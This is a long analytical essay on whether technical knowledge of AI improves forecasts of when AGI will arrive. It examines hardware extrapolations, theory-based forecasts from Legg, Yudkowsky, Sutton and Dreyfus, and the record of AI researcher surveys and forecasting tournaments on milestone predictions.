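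Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain could do backpropagation. One reason is that backpropagation sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards, while connections between neurons work in one direction. In the two-weight network from earlier, the slope for w₁ was −2 × w₂ × x, or −12, so it depended on w₂, which was 3. A brain would need a separate backward connection that somehow kept the same strength as w₂.

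In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that networks can learn without this match. They sent the error back through fixed random weights, and under certain conditions the networks did as well as with ordinary backpropagation. With a backward weight of 1 in place of 3, the slope for w₁ is −4. This is the wrong size but has the right sign, so w₁ still moves in the direction that reduces the error. A negative backward weight would at first move w₁ the wrong way.

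Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, has answered the other common objections to the idea that brains use it. The brain seems to have no teacher supplying correct answers, but it could learn by predicting its own input, as language models do. Neurons send all-or-nothing spikes, but the rate of spiking can represent a number. A neuron would have to carry both a signal and an error, but changes in its activity over time might represent the error. These replies make it plausible that a brain could do something like backpropagation, but they are not evidence that brains do.

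The conclusion about timelines would be doubtful even with that evidence. One commenter pointed out that backpropagation is just an efficient way to calculate gradients, so it only matters whether the brain follows gradients by some method. Another objected, more damagingly, that a learning method is only part of a learning system. A child may learn language from relatively little speech because evolution has already shaped the network that does the learning. If so, AI could be missing something in the brain's structure, and finding that the brain uses backpropagation would not provide it.

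The history of deep learning supports this objection. Plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers all learn by backpropagation, yet they differ greatly in what they can learn from the same amount of computation. So even if the brain also used backpropagation, that would not make a 1990 network nearly as good as a brain.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was similarly optimistic about progress, for reasons that did not involve the brain. He guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could come close to that year's best results in about three years. If that is right, ideas are fairly easy to find once the hardware exists, and a missing one may not delay AI for long. Nobody can run that experiment either, but his guess is at least about how long discoveries take, which the comparison with the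 brain leaves out.

### Knowing what would remove a limit

The hybrid models of 2026 are a good test of what technical knowledge is worth to a forecaster. Their state-space layers keep a running summary of the input, so a forecaster might naturally assume that they can track a chain of swaps in a single pass and no longer have the old limit.

Merrill and colleagues proved that common state-space designs have much the same limit as transformers. Roughly, many of these layers update the state by scaling each number in it separately, and scaling cannot exchange the contents of two boxes. In experiments, a simple recurrent network learned the swap task with one layer, while transformers and two standard state-space designs could not learn it with a fixed number of layers as the lists grew. After a small change that let each token determine how the parts of the state mix, one state-space layer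 learned the task and could still train in parallel. The researchers left open whether this change would be practical in a large language model.

A forecaster who understands this much can ask how a particular layer updates its state and whether the model writes out its steps, rather than judging the model's abilities from the word "recurrent" in a product announcement or a proof that transformers can't track state. They also know which changes would remove the limit. They still have to estimate when a laboratory will find such a change worth making, and how much it will matter for the milestone they are forecasting.

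## Whether a strong theory can replace knowledge of current research

Some forecasters would skip questions about state-space layers because they think they can derive a date, or at least a direction, from their general theory of intelligence or technical progress. A sound theory of this kind would be very useful, because it would still hold when architectures change, as they do every few years.

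"Theory" here covers very different things. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computer hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, reasoned about intelligence itself and how few resources a machine would need to produce it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern generalised about what makes AI research succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the leading researchers of the 1960s had misunderstood how people think. Enough time has passed to check many of their predictions.

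### Hardware that matches a brain

Moravec, a roboticist, published his forecast in *Mind Children* (1988). He began with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to do the same work. He estimated that the whole brain would take about 10,000 times as much computation, or 10¹³ operations a second. Extrapolating from a graph of past computing power, he expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to reach human level, by about 2010.

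This method tolerates large errors. If computing power grows a thousandfold every decade, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only 3.3 years. The hardware also arrived in time, but nobody knew how to make it think. Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) dates the first machine of the required speed to 2008. By raw arithmetic speed, Japan's Earth Simulator qualified in 2002, when it reached about 36 trillion operations a second.

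Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky defends him, though the omission looks like an obvious mistake today. In 1988, a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it without a vast training phase, and researchers couldn't train networks more than about three layers deep because the gradients vanished or exploded. As late as 2007, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models, because there was no standard way to put all that computation into one better model. Moravec could not have learned from a graph of hardware that AI would come to depend on enormous training runs.

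In 2001 Kurzweil, an inventor and author, used a higher figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from late 2022, does about 8 × 10¹³ standard operations a second, some 240 times too few, although the gap is nearer 30 times at the low precision that AI models can use. Yet Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, looks far more plausible now than it did in 2001. If it turns out to be right, companies' spending of billions of dollars on data centres will have made up for the slower hardware.

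Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, found this record hard to judge. In a comment on the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Norvig wrote that some of Kurzweil's forecasts seemed to rest on little more than the observation that other things had grown exponentially. But he added that many of the forecasts had come true, certainly more than his own, and that over time he had come to lean towards Kurzweil's side.

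### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, may be the best example of a forecaster with a strong theory. From about 1999 he expected roughly human-level AI in 2025. In December 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, he published a probability distribution in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. His most likely year was 2025, his mean was 2028, and he gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Neural networks impressed few people at the time. Gwern recalls that even their most enthusiastic promoters had little to show beyond contests in reading handwritten digits.

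Legg started by graphing the speed of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years, and predicted that they would reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power would probably not be the obstacle, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms.

Legg turned to neuroscience to answer it. The brain seemed to use temporal-difference learning, a method in which a learner improves its predictions of reward by comparing each one with the next. AI researchers already had this method, so Legg took the finding as a hint that they were on the way to a working design. The cortex, which handles most perception and thought, was the hard part. He didn't expect neuroscientists to be much help with it for at least five years, but guessed that machine learning researchers would develop a substitute within ten years from techniques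 such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis.

The hardware forecast held up well. The fastest supercomputer of 2020, Fugaku, reached about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Supercomputers now look unlikely to reach 10²⁰ on the same benchmark before 2030, but AI doesn't need arithmetic as precise as the benchmark requires. In 2024 the company xAI assembled a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which can in principle do about 10²⁰ operations a second at lower precision.

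The neuroscience mattered much less. Looking back in 2023, Gwern thought that about half of Legg's confidence had come from hardware and half from excitement about the brain. Gwern wrote that most of DeepMind's brain-inspired research has since fallen out of use, and that the transformer draws on neuroscience even less than most designs do. This is slightly unfair to Legg, who in his 2009 post expected machine learning to fill the cortex's role. He was right that large learned models would fill that role, though none of the techniques he named became the main one.

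A good forecast made partly for the wrong reasons is weak evidence for the theory behind it, because many people were making forecasts. If 20 people each picked a year at random between 2000 and 2100, the chance that at least one would be within three years of the right answer is about three in four, and people would now be discussing that person's theory. Legg did better than a random guesser, since he gave a range, kept the same central date for over a decade and built a company on the idea. He also made a prediction that could be checked sooner: in 2011 he expected a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned, within eight years. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, more than two years late and without hearing.

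Anyone who wants to use the theory again needs to know which of Legg's reasons were wrong. Fast computers lead to AI by a certain date only if the algorithms arrive in time, and Legg expected them to in large part because of the neuroscience. By 2023, when IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years* reported that he still gave even odds for 2028, he had a simpler explanation that left out the brain. Computing power and data were both growing exponentially, so people would have strong reasons to look for algorithms that could use them. This explanation fits what happened better, but it gives no estimate of how long the search will take.

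Carl Shulman, a reader of the 2009 post, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when other experts disagreed. Shulman cited Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT researcher who knew both AI and the brain and strongly rejected the estimate. Legg answered that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, a field Legg thought unlikely to help. But Legg's range soon widened. In 2009 he gave a 10% chance to all dates before 2018 or after 2036, while in a 2011 interview he gave 10% to dates after 2050 alone.

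Legg may also have changed what he is forecasting. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025) explains that he now applies that date to minimal AGI, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full" AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. If "roughly human level" in 1999 meant something closer to full AGI, his forecast has slipped by several years. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

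Legg used current research as well as theory. In 2009 he was a researcher at University College London, where he followed the work on deep belief networks closely. His post mentions a paper in which graphics cards trained these networks up to about 100 times faster than ordinary processors. AlexNet's success three years later depended on graphics cards, so this remark was closer to what happened than anything he wrote about the brain in that post.

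### The requirement nobody can graph

Yudkowsky's essay attacks every forecast that gets from the brain's computation to a date, from Moravec's to Cotra's biological anchors. He says that the date depends on the computing power available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AGI becomes possible when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

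Here H is the hardware available at time t, K is what people know by then, and R is the hardware that AGI requires given that knowledge. There are good graphs of H, but nobody knows how to measure K, and almost nobody has any idea what R is. More knowledge can only lower R, so H and R should eventually meet, but a forecaster who can graph only H can't say when.

Yudkowsky thinks the brain doesn't supply the missing line. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that chips and brains use energy differently, and he thinks they would use computation just as differently. The comparison goes a bit too far, because training computation predicts a network's loss for a given architecture, whereas electricity predicts it only through the computation it powers. But he is right that the numbers hold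 only for a particular method, and that a better method changes them.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's model against past progress. The model assumed that better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years. If so, researchers using only pre-2017 techniques should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its computation. Yudkowsky didn't believe this, and a later comparison of LSTMs with transformers by Gundlach and colleagues supports him. It found that the gap in computation was far more than twofold, even in much smaller models.

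As in the earlier worked example, an unknown requirement matters less when growth is fast. By Yudkowsky's count, Cotra's training estimate was about ten trillion times the single-brain figure that earlier forecasters had used. Growing by that factor takes 43 years at Moravec's rate of a thousandfold per decade, but only about 12 years at the earlier example's rate of 12-fold per year. The objection is therefore much stronger against a forecast made in 1988 than against one made now.

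In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy when it commissioned Cotra's report, defended using the anchors as a rough upper limit. He argued that if an extremely wasteful method of building AGI would work and will be affordable by some year, somebody will probably have AGI by then, through either that method or a cheaper one that nobody has thought of yet, so the unknown algorithm could only make the date earlier.

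Yudkowsky had anticipated this and replied that the wasteful method might not work at all. He suspected that GPT models would stop improving with size not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design probably would work, given decades of further innovation. The dispute had begun with general claims about intelligence and forecasting, but it now depended on how capable transformers could become, which neither man could settle with his general theory.

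They also disagreed about what past failures show. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that AI forecasts always put the arrival 30 years away, as Cotra's did. Karnofsky replied that the rule fits the data poorly and that his own median was 40 years. He called Moravec's forecast impressive for a technology that nobody knew how to build. That is generous, because Moravec forecast a wait of 22 to 32 years, while Karnofsky himself expected transformative AI around 2060, 72 years after Moravec wrote. If AGI arrives around 2030, the wait will have been 42 years and the praise will be easier to accept.

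*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) sides with Yudkowsky on method. Multiplying rough guesses often works because the errors partly cancel. With five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But a single guess about something nobody understands can be wrong by any amount and ruin the whole estimate. The essay also objects to Scott Alexander's defence that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancelled out. Its analogy is an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of generous aliens. The middle of the forecast might look sensible, but a prime minister would be right to doubt the economist's method.

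A commenter on that essay tells the story of a retired engineer who fixes a machine by marking one spot with chalk. He bills the company $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. The story is meant to show that good forecasting depends on similar knowledge, which a 169-page report can't convey. That may be true, but other people can't inspect such knowledge, so they have to judge it by the forecaster's record.

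### Yudkowsky's record on deep learning

As a teenager in 1999, Yudkowsky called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control, and expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015. He cites these forecasts in his own essay and says he no longer reasons that way. He has given few dates more recently. Astral Codex Ten reports that he accepted a bet at even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, when Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031.

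Yudkowsky did better on the general direction, arguing that the bio anchors forecast was too late because either deep learning would succeed quickly or impatient researchers would find something better first. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, calls this reasoning basically right, although the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* counts the extra computation that models now use while answering as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter there disagrees, because that computation soon becomes too expensive to keep increasing as companies did with training.

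Yudkowsky's forecast about transformers was worse. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought stacking more transformer layers would lead, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. Gwern stresses that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, and mainly objected that nobody would understand them well enough to trust them with much power. Gwern adds that Yudkowsky, like nearly everyone else, misjudged the timing. Another commenter, an early supporter of neural networks, thinks Yudkowsky made a deeper mistake that also undermines much of what his circle believes about AI safety.

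Since 2024, companies have added large amounts of reinforcement learning to the GPT recipe, so the systems of 2026 don't show what that recipe could have achieved alone. But GPT-4 was close to the original recipe, and it surprised him.

The essay also contains a smaller forecasting error. Yudkowsky used mixtures of experts to show how training might get cheaper because he didn't really expect them to go anywhere, and he didn't want to advertise a technique that he thought would work. Mixtures of experts are now common in leading models. His theory correctly implied that somebody would find a cheaper method, but he couldn't use it to predict which method or when. He more or less says this himself, since he thinks that only a handful of leading researchers could have foreseen the move to gradient descent, and that even people at the front of the field may get no more than two years' warning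 of AGI. So he does not offer his theory as a substitute for knowledge of frontier research in predicting when AGI will arrive.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that building researchers' own understanding of a problem into a program helps for a while, but general methods that can use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually do better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

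A forecaster can use the rule to decide which methods to bet on, but can't get a date from it, because it doesn't specify how much computation a given ability requires. The rule also wasn't enough to identify deep learning in advance. Yudkowsky points out that advocates of "statistical learning" already believed something similar before the deep learning boom, but they were averaging dozens of small models rather than training one enormous network.

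People who accept the bitter lesson can also disagree about whether language models will lead to early AGI or fall behind other systems. Language models seem to strongly support the lesson, because a simple training method with huge amounts of computation outperformed decades of work on hand-written grammars. But in a 2025 interview Sutton himself doubted this, because language models learn from text that people wrote and so also depend on human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

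Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after the release of GPT-3, argues that once researchers have an architecture that keeps improving with size, they can train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated abilities will appear without anyone designing them. This happens because a network first lowers its loss by learning easy things such as spelling and grammar. After that, its remaining errors are in places where prediction requires facts or reasoning, so further training pushes it to learn those too. This implied that GPT-3's successors would gain new abilities with no fundamental change in design, and for several years they did.

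The hypothesis is harder to apply than to state because it covers only architectures that scale. Yudkowsky's example is support vector machines, a popular method before deep learning, which a well-informed observer could rule out as a path to AGI because they didn't keep improving with more computation. LSTMs are a harder case because they do improve with size, but more slowly than transformers. To know where the hypothesis holds, a forecaster needs results from people who have trained the models.

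Gwern came to the hypothesis through such results. He attributes his success to having followed the deep learning literature much more closely than Yudkowsky did, collecting cases in which a bigger network did better. The commenter who had favoured neural networks early says he realised some time between 2010 and 2014 that gradient descent with a few simple tricks was a good general way to train large networks, and that the feared traps in training were mostly a problem for small ones. Both men got their strong theory from current research.

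### Dreyfus and the limits of symbolic AI

Dreyfus is the obvious example of an outsider who was right when the experts were wrong. He was teaching philosophy at MIT when he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. The leading approach at the time, symbolic AI, represented knowledge as explicit facts and rules, and its practitioners were very confident. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

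Dreyfus compared these claims with the programs' results and saw early success on simple problems, followed by very slow progress. He explained this pattern with ideas from the philosophers Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Wittgenstein. In his account, a skilled person usually sees what matters in a situation without consulting rules. A program that has only rules needs further rules for when to apply them, and those need rules of their own, without end.

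In 1960, the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "the box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen is an enclosure for a child or an animal, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Programmers could add that fact by hand, but there are millions like it.

Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, replied in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. He accused Dreyfus of misdescribing the programs and of treating unsolved technical problems as permanent limits on computers. He could also cite Dreyfus's own loss in 1967 to Mac Hack, an MIT chess program. Dreyfus had earlier written dismissively about chess programs, including one that lost to a ten-year-old. He answered that he had only described the programs of 1965.

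Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence. Simon's 20 years ended in 1985 without anything close to the machines he had predicted. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand and didn't produce general intelligence either. But Papert had a point about permanent limits. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, without anything like a grandmaster's feel for the board. Language models now easily interpret the sentence about the box in the pen.

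Dreyfus himself noticed that neural networks fit part of his account, because they learn from examples and don't consult a list of rules. In a 1988 article, he and his brother Stuart judged neural networks more favourably than symbolic programs, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of the human body, human needs and human culture. Models with no body or needs now do a great deal of intellectual work, so their doubt looks wrong for most cognitive tasks, though physical skills have come more slowly. Papert wasn't a good guide to neural networks either. *Perceptrons*, the book he published with Marvin Minsky in 1969, put many researchers off them.

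Dreyfus gave no date for AGI, and his theory couldn't have supplied one. It explained why a particular method would stall, much as vanishing gradients explained why recurrent networks were hard to train. He had also read the reports of the research he was criticising and could tell which programs had stopped improving. An outsider who had read only Heidegger would have had a much weaker case.

### Uncertainty in the exponent

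Aaronson, by contrast, had years of training in theoretical computer science and had taken several AI courses between 1998 and 2003. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it could plausibly take thousands of years. He described his uncertainty as "in the exponent", meaning that he was unsure of even the order of magnitude.

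In his 2023 post, Aaronson accepts that he was wrong not to take an early arrival of AI more seriously. He thought he was expressing deep uncertainty, but he had treated "nothing much will change" as the default and asked only the other side for proof. Suppose someone spreads their uncertainty evenly over the exponent, so that waits of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 are equally likely. That person should give AI a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and about a 33% chance within 20. Saying "it could take thousands of years" is consistent with those numbers but makes an early arrival sound much less likely than they imply.

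Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that would have let him predict what was coming. He came close in 2014, when it struck him that a chatbot trained on all the text on the internet should be far better than the chatbots of the day. He wondered why the experts weren't building one, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know about.

Mikhail Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, knew more of the relevant theory than Aaronson and says it misled him. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Belkin recalls that around 2010 researchers thought they understood learning fairly well. Their theory suggested that the progress AI has since made should be impossible with any foreseeable method, and that new methods might take 100 years or even 1,000. He concludes that researchers had greatly overestimated both their theoretical understanding and the complexity of human intelligence.

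Overfitting was one source of the trouble. According to the usual advice, a model with far more adjustable numbers than training examples will memorise the examples and do badly on new ones, so large neural networks should have done badly too. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks could memorise a training set even when every label was random. The same networks did well on new images when trained with correct labels, so a limit on how much they could memorise couldn't explain why they did well. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described "double descent", in which errors on new examples rise as a model approaches the size at which it can just memorise its training data, then fall again as it gets bigger.

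### Whether deep learning has a theory to know

*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning* argues roughly that the people who build the models may know no better than the theorists did. It says many people expect AGI this century because surveyed experts do. But if those experts can't explain why their models work, their forecasts come more from watching rapid progress, which anyone can do, than from understanding how networks learn. The post concludes that an expert's view of timelines may be fairly close to a layperson's.

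Deep learning now has parts of a theory, and engineers use some of them. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how the starting weights and learning rates should change as a network gets wider, so that the best settings for a small model remain the best for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size.

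Scaling laws also have partial explanations. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, starts from the idea that a network represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. For two random directions in a space of m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. Doubling a model's width, m, therefore halves the interference, and if interference causes most of the error due to limited size, it halves that error as well. When designers increase the number of layers in proportion to the width, the number of parameters, N, grows as m³, so the error should fall as N^(−1/3). That exponent, 0.33, is close to the 0.34 that DeepMind's researchers measured in 2022.

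Overfitting has become less mysterious as well. In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that older mathematical tools can explain it if one measures how strongly a network prefers simple solutions instead of counting its parameters. Tony Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) studied diffusion models, which generate images. As the training set grew, the training time needed to produce good images stayed about the same, but the time before the model began to memorise its examples grew in proportion to the size of the set. With enough data, there is therefore a long period in which training can stop after the images become good and before memorisation begins.

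A forecaster can't derive an AI timeline from these results, because they concern loss, tuning and memorisation rather than what a model can do. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that nobody understood deep learning well enough to predict which abilities would appear at which scale. The claim that builders lack a theory is still correct when it comes to predicting abilities.

Builders' dates may still be better than a layperson's, because builders have measurements, and people can predict a good deal from measurements they can't explain. Engineers improved steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of their efficiency in 1824, and they knew much more than their customers about what next year's engine would do. Carnot's theory established a maximum efficiency for any engine, which experience couldn't have done. Deep learning theory has no comparable limit on ability,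 so nobody can say from theory how far current methods are from their limit.

The post treats the lack of a theory as a reason to distrust experts. According to one reply, the same logic implies that experts with a theory deserve more trust, but the symbolic AI experts of 50 years ago had a theory of intelligence, and trusting their predicted dates would have been a mistake. It would be fair to answer that only a correct theory should count, but Simon's theory looked correct to Simon, and learning theory looked correct to Belkin in 2010. A theory deserves trust when people have tested it on cases like the one they want to predict, and nobody can do that yet for AGI.

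A second reply is that the reason for doubting experts' forecasts also weakens the technical objection made by the post's author, who has studied and used deep learning models and believes that general intelligence requires something qualitatively different from GPT-3. If nobody understands why these networks work, nobody is in a good position to say what they will never do. Another commenter asked why a timeline of more than 50 years should be the default that others have to argue against.

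The author conceded much of this. They put the chance of AGI within 50 years below 50% but called the justification very weak. On a scale where 0 is the state of AI in the 1950s and 100 is AGI, they couldn't tell whether the field had reached 5, 0.5 or 0.05. If progress continued at a constant rate, AGI would be more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years away, respectively. Nothing in the state of deep learning theory supports any of these figures.

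## How accurate technical experts have been about AI progress

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in the 2040s, but people have also forecast many smaller steps, such as when AI would write a good school essay or win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and many of those have now happened. If technical knowledge improves AI forecasts, the people with the most of it should have predicted these steps more accurately than everyone else.

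In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no advantage for experts. The experts disagreed considerably with one another, and their dates were similar to those of non-experts and to older predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The sample wasn't representative, since it included only published predictions, and it predates the deep learning boom that AlexNet started that year.

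### Four surveys of AI researchers

Surveys give a fairer sample. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions that year were the same as in 2016 and 2022. The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

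| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the two milestones has therefore appeared in every survey, although it has narrowed. Other inconsistencies are harder to explain by differences in definition. In 2016, researchers asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images at a certain level said 2020, while those asked for the chance that AI would do this by 2026 also said 50%. The same survey found that respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74, though both groups had published at the same conferences.

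The researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier over eight years, in three revisions that all went the same way. Someone who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have revised their forecast that way. The three revisions are therefore evidence that the researchers were learning too slowly, but only weak evidence, because the surveys mostly reached different people each time and the first revision was only one year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that combining the answers into one date takes several judgement calls, so a one-year change may mean nothing.

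The samples also leave out some of the people who know most about current systems. In 2024 AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and about 10% replied, down from 21% in 2016. Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates in 2023, which suggests that differences in who replied did not skew that year's sample much. But Portfolio reports that staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because they publish less than they used to at the venues that supply the invitation list.

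By October 2026, researchers disagreed even about whether AGI already existed. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a small survey of 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers found that 22.3% thought it did, while 52.4% thought it still required a fundamental breakthrough. The organisers had given everyone the same definition of AGI.

### How the milestone forecasts turned out

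The surveys also asked about narrower achievements, 32 of them in 2016. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded these forecasts in 2023 and at first found them astonishingly good. Researchers had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had correctly predicted that 2023 would be the year AI could write an essay good enough for a high school history class. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best human Angry Birds players by then, and it hadn't.

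The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate, even though respondents had six more years of evidence. Nine milestones arrived earlier than they expected, and none arrived on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% intervals. Several had already happened when the respondents answered. For example, a poker program beat leading professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this in 2027.

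ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, by the judges' ruling, met five milestones that were still open when people answered. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Confusion about questions on things already achieved can't explain that error. They predicted the order of the milestones hardly better than the dates. The correlation between the expected and actual order was between 0.1 and 0.2.

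Alexander suspects that respondents based their forecasts on how hard a task sounded. In both surveys, they placed easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if respondents had repeated the same waiting times, and not at all if they had kept their original dates. People who answered this way in 2016 looked accurate because the medium tasks did take about six years.

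Another problem with grading the 2016 forecasts in 2023 is that most of the far-off ones could not be scored. Nobody could yet tell whether a forecast of 2066 was too early, and it was clearly too late only if the event had already happened. Several of these forecasts concerned mathematics, and they have since turned out to be very inaccurate. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. Respondents in 2022 said 2037, but in 2023 the answer was 22 years away, or 2045, according to VentureBeat.

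In December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares this forecast with later events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2054 date was odd even at the time, because it came 12 years after the researchers' own date for machines that do every task better than people. Better-than-human mathematicians might still need years to solve such a problem, so the two dates don't strictly contradict each other, but few people who had thought about both questions together would have answered them that way.

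Most survey respondents probably hadn't thought much about AI timelines. Alexander points out that many of them had built a vision program or helped a robot arm to assemble cars, and may never have considered when AI would reach human level. They have contributory expertise in some part of the field, but they had to give probabilities about the whole field.

In 2020, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website that scores its members' predictions, expected general AI in the late 2030s or early 2040s, while AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) around 2060. By 2022, Metaculus users had moved their forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s, while the researchers' forecast had hardly changed. Metaculus used an easier milestone, but that explains little of the difference, because its users expected AI to beat humans at everything only one to five years after reaching it.

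These forecasters knew enough about the technology to see what a new result implied for their forecasts. Their dates moved much earlier in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a language model called PaLM, and some users explained that it had confirmed a scaling law they had previously only thought plausible. But their dates were also unstable. They had cut 20 years after GPT-3, then added 15 back for no obvious reason. On 56 resolved AI questions, Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88, about 70% of its usual margin of 1.25. This could mean that AI is harder to forecast, that these particular questions were harder, or that users knew less about AI than about other things.

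### The persuasion tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people, roughly half specialists and half superforecasters, answered the same questions. They forecast on their own and then tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the accuracy scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

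Overall, the best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance, whereas educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Tetlock found much the same pattern in politics, where informed people beat uninformed ones but specialists did little better than other informed people.

The AI questions came out differently. For each question, the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

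| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

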